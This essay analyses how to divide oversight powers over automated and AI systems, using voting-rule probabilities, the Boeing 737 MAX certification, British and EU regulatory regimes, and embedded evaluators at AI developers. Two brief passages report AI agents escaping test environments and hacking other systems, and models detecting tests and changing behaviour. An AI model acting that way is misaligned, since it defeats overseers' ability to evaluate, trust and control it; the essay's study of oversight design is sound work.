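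*P* = Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Here *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*.

Suppose three overseers examine new automated systems. Each misses 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, so the probability *p* that an overseer approves a system is 0.2 for a dangerous system and 0.9 for a safe one.

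| Rule | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If three overseers each independently miss 20% of dangerous systems and any one of them can block, only 0.8% of dangerous systems pass. If all three must agree to block, one mistaken approval lets a system through, and 48.8% pass, compared with 20% under a single overseer. Majority voting passes fewer dangerous systems than a single overseer and also blocks fewer safe ones.

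The choice between majority voting and individual vetoes depends on how common and how harmful dangerous systems are. If 50 of 1,000 proposed systems are dangerous, majority voting passes about five of them and blocks 27 safe systems. With individual vetoes, fewer than one dangerous system passes on average, but the overseers block 257 safe ones. Vetoes are worthwhile only if approving a dangerous system does at least 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If half the proposed systems are dangerous, that figure falls to about 2.5. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that an organisation should require more approvals as its mix of projects gets worse.

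If the three overseers review systems one after another and stop at the first refusal, they carry out about 2,640 reviews for the 1,000 systems instead of 3,000. But if each review takes a month, approving a safe system takes three months, compared with one month if all three review it at the same time.

A government can accidentally create the weakest rule, which requires only one approval. In a 1985 draft of their first paper, Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that this rule is equivalent to requiring everyone to agree on a refusal. If a supplier that one regulator has turned down can apply to another, three regulators will together pass nearly half the dangerous systems. To prevent this, each regulator has to tell the others what it has refused, and they have to treat that refusal as binding.

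### Overseers who read the same report

The figures in the table are for overseers who make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three overseers rely on the developer's test report, and that for one dangerous system in ten the report conceals a fault, so all three miss it. They miss other faults independently, and each still misses 20% of dangerous systems overall.

| Rule | Dangerous systems that pass, independent misses | Dangerous systems that pass, same misleading report |
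|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Two must agree to block | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| All must agree to block | 48.8% | 36.8% |

Individual vetoes now let through about twelve times as many dangerous systems as before, and they block the same number of safe ones if false alarms are still independent. They are better than majority voting only if approving a dangerous system does more than about 156 times as much harm as losing a safe one. The last rule improves because the overseers more often miss the same systems, but it is still the worst of the three.

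Sah and Stiglitz showed that a large enough committee of independent members would make almost no mistakes, although so many evaluations would cost too much in practice. Adding overseers who read the same report would help little, as would adding a fourth check based on the same tax records. But if any overseer could veto a system, and just one of the three ran its own tests and so missed a random 20% of dangerous systems, only 2.2% of dangerous systems would pass.

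The law review article *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* draws a similar lesson from American laws that both public agencies and private plaintiffs can enforce. It argues that this overlap can make up for errors and missing information if the enforcers are diverse. In a dispute over benefits, for instance, an inspector may have the agency's files while the claimant's lawyer has the payslips.

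### Landau's case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau made an influential case for overlapping agencies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article opens with a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". An organisation without duplication works only if every part is perfectly reliable, yet reformers of public administration wanted to remove all duplication from government.

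Landau had two main arguments for redundancy. The first, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about American military purchasing, is that small additions of redundancy bring large gains in reliability. This is the same calculation as the one for independent overseers, and it has the same weakness. The second, quoted in the same blog's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), is that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. The blog's example is rocket launches. The American military paid over $400 million per launch on average until a second supplier, SpaceX, showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million.

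The second argument is more useful for automated decisions because it does not require full independence. If a benefits agency estimates that 2% of its decisions are wrong and an audit office finds 5%, at least one of them has made a mistake, and both have a reason to look for it. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) quotes the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell as saying that coordination between agencies is not always desirable and that conflict can bring substantial benefits.

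Overlap can also protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Freeman and Rossi note in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that capture is more expensive when several agencies share authority, because companies have to spread their lobbying across them.

These arguments assume that each agency keeps doing its share of the work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objects that earlier theories treated agencies' actions as fixed, although agencies have their own aims and decide how hard to work. An inspector who knows that two other bodies will check the same software may do less. Sagan feared the same effect from adding guards.

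### Delay, gaps and contradictory orders

Freeman and Rossi argue that severe fragmentation of authority among agencies can worsen systemic risk if no agency is responsible for the whole. They quote a joke by President Barack Obama about salmon, which the Interior Department handled in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. The problem was more serious in food safety, where 15 federal agencies had a role. Congress's audit office concluded in 2008 that their oversight was inconsistent, their coordination poor and their use of resources inefficient. In finance, five federal agencies could make inconsistent demands on the same institution, while some nonbank companies had no such regulator.

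Oversight of American sentencing software has a similar gap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how courts and state authorities have restricted or withdrawn risk-scoring tools, so no single failure can compromise the whole country. But nobody monitors the tools across state lines, and the states do not share performance data. If the same fault appeared in five states, each might treat it as a local problem.

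Several overseers can also give contradictory orders. Suppose a data protection authority tells the invented benefits agency to delete claimants' records after one year, and an audit office tells it to keep them for seven so that it can correct past errors. The agency will have to break one order unless the two bodies settle the question first.

Dividing these powers also makes responsibility harder to assign. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts the political scientist Herman Finer's 1941 argument that ministers can answer for their departments only if lines of command are clear. If three bodies approve faulty software, each can say it relied on the other two.

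Existing overlap may not have a safety purpose. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, attributes much of the duplication in American government to congressional committees, which have overlapping responsibilities and protect their own programmes. If three bodies supervise the same software, an official should therefore check whether they use different evidence before counting them as three safeguards.

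Merging all the agencies would remove the contradictions, but also the comparisons that Landau valued. Freeman and Rossi prefer to coordinate the agencies through compulsory consultation, written agreements and joint rules. In the example of the deleted records, the two authorities could agree that the agency keeps the records for seven years but only auditors can open them after the first year.

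### One person with a switch

Consultation can take too long in an emergency. Suppose the hypothetical agency's software starts refusing every claim, wrongly refusing 400 people an hour. If three bodies must agree in turn to stop it, and each needs four working hours to decide, 4,800 people will be wrongly refused. A duty manager who could stop it alone within half an hour would limit the number to 200.

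But one person can be wrong, and there may be nobody else with the authority to correct the mistake. Someone who regularly works with a supplier may also come to trust its assurances and hesitate to stop its product. And an official who can switch off any company's software could use that power against a company that has criticised the government.

Concentrated authority can still work if other bodies can question how the holder uses it. Rost gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines and medical devices regulator, the best accountability rating among the arrangements he examined. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. It can order recalls or withdraw its approval, but it also publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and answers to Congress. The rating is one researcher's judgement, and it covers mostly narrow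 software that the FDA's reviewers can still assess.

### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to an aircraft manufacturer's employees. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. For the Boeing 737 MAX, however, Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

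The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

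A US House committee later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did delegated work. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union followed a day later, and the United States the day after that. This supports Landau, because overseers with separate authority did not have to wait for the FAA to change its mind. Before the crashes, however, the same foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, which relied on Boeing, so most of the overseers' evidence came from one company.

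In 2020 Congress kept the FAA's system of delegating work but tightened it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and the law forbids managers from interfering with them. Similar protection would make sense for a software supplier's safety staff, but the regulator would still need to run some tests of its own.

### British powers over critical suppliers

Under Britain's regime for critical third parties, the financial regulators can supervise a supplier directly only after the Treasury has decided that it is critical. This protects companies from a regulator that wants to extend its own reach, but it also means that the regulators must wait for the Treasury even when they think a supplier needs supervision.

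The regime's rules took effect in January 2025. In April 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) quoted Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that monitors the Treasury, as saying the powers were still "sitting unused". The committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year. A Treasury minister replied that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026, but would not say which companies it was considering.

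The Treasury may have good reasons for taking time, since designation imposes costs and a badly chosen list could miss important suppliers. But the power offers no protection until the Treasury uses it. Parliament could set a deadline for each decision and require the Treasury to publish its reasons if it rejects the regulators' recommendation to designate a supplier.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

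The European Union has concentrated authority over the largest AI models in the European Commission. According to *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026), the Commission has exclusive power to supervise the providers of these models and enforce their duties under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, but they cannot use these powers themselves.

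A provider therefore has one regulator to satisfy instead of 27, and the Commission can build expertise that a small country could not afford. But companies know whom to lobby, and if the Commission overlooks a dangerous model, no other body can use the same powers to correct the mistake.

Reuters reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, even a regulator with exclusive authority has a gap in its powers.

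### Political choices inside technical duties

Providers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harm to "society as a whole". Palumbo points out that the law leaves companies to choose which of these risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places a similar duty on the largest platforms and search engines. It covers risks to values it does not define, such as civic discourse.

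Broughton Micova and Calef (2023), in *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment under the DSA*, found no agreement in the EU on what a good condition or a failure would look like in many of these areas. Banking regulators, by contrast, can calculate when an institution has run out of capital.

A model provider that wants to reduce the risk to civic discourse could stop its model from writing aggressive political advertisements. That might reduce the number of misleading messages, but it would also hurt small parties that cannot afford copywriters. If the company makes this choice on its own, a private business has set a rule for elections. If it does so because an official hinted that the Commission would approve, the regulator has influenced political speech without issuing a decision that anyone can challenge in court.

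A vague duty is useful because legislators cannot list every danger from a technology that changes each year. They can still decide which public functions matter most and what would count as failure. For income support, a legislature might define failure as more than 1% of eligible people waiting over four weeks for a first payment. Regulators and companies could then use their expertise to work out how to prevent it.

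### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI developers have let outsiders inspect them from within. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

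Inside access helps with the problem of misleading reports, because evaluators who can look at unreleased models and internal records depend less on what the company chooses to tell them. But they can only inspect, so if they find a serious danger, the company still decides whether to stop. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority that can give the bank orders.

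Working inside a company can also weaken an inspector's independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating the inspectors and paying them from a fund the company does not control would reduce this risk.

Redaction has legitimate uses, because a report might otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to carry out an attack. But readers cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a password or the main finding. The evaluators could publish the length of each redaction, the reason for it and whether it changes their conclusions. A regulator could receive the complete report.

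METR works at both companies, so it can compare them, but a danger that its methods miss may go unnoticed at both. Different evaluators can also miss the same danger if the model misleads them. Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and concludes that greater disclosure may not solve this problem.

### A workable division for the benefits agency

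The invented benefits agency could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve new or changed software | Director of benefits | Only after the inspector has published its test results |
| Inspect | National audit office, using its own test cases | Cannot approve software or accept money from the agency |
| Stop the software at once | Duty manager, director or inspector, each acting alone | 48 hours |
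| Extend the stop or allow a restart | Panel of the agency, the inspector and the data protection authority | Two votes of three, with published reasons |
| Review any of these decisions | Court | Cannot approve software itself |

The inspector has no role in approving software, because it would then have to report on its own mistakes. The United States made a similar separation in aviation. The FAA certifies aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. The Board can criticise FAA decisions it took no part in, but it can only recommend changes. The hypothetical agency's inspector has somewhat more power, because it can order a short stop.

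One person should be able to stop the software, but restarting it should require at least two. Suppose the three panel members have the same error rates as the overseers in the first table, and each can stop the software alone. They stop 99.2% of dangerous systems and 27.1% of safe ones. They then use the 48 hours to collect new evidence and reassess each stopped system. If this reduces both of each member's error rates to 5%, and their new mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly restarts about 0.7% of the stopped dangerous systems and keeps about 0.7% of the stopped safe ones off. Over both stages, 1.5% of dangerous systems continue to run and 0.2% of safe ones stay off. This is much better than a single vote under any of the three rules, although it interrupts about a quarter of safe systems for two days.

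Most of this gain comes from the new evidence. If the members only repeat their first opinions, the result is the same as with ordinary majority voting, and 10.4% of dangerous systems keep running. The person who orders the stop should therefore have to preserve the records and say what evidence would justify a restart.

The time limit keeps one person from making an emergency power permanent, but only if someone else decides whether to extend it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because presidents had renewed it every year. In the invented agency, the person who stopped the software cannot extend the stop alone or issue a second order on the same evidence.

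The rules also have to cover a panel that fails to meet. Restarting the software automatically would reward delay, while leaving it off would let one person's order stand indefinitely. A sensible default is a partial stop, in which the software resumes only the decisions the fault does not affect and clerks handle the rest until the panel votes.

A court can check whether the official had the power to give the order, whether there was evidence for it and whether similar systems were treated similarly. Judges are less suited to deciding whether a model is technically safe. They also have to act quickly, because a three-year case, like the one over South Africa's grant, would end too late to affect a 48-hour stop. The agency could ask for a hearing within a week, and the full or partial stop would remain in place until then unless the judge found it plainly unlawful.

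Providers can also challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. People harmed because a regulator did nothing have a harder task, since there may be no decision to challenge. Requiring regulators to answer documented warnings within 30 days, with reasons, would give these people a decision to challenge.
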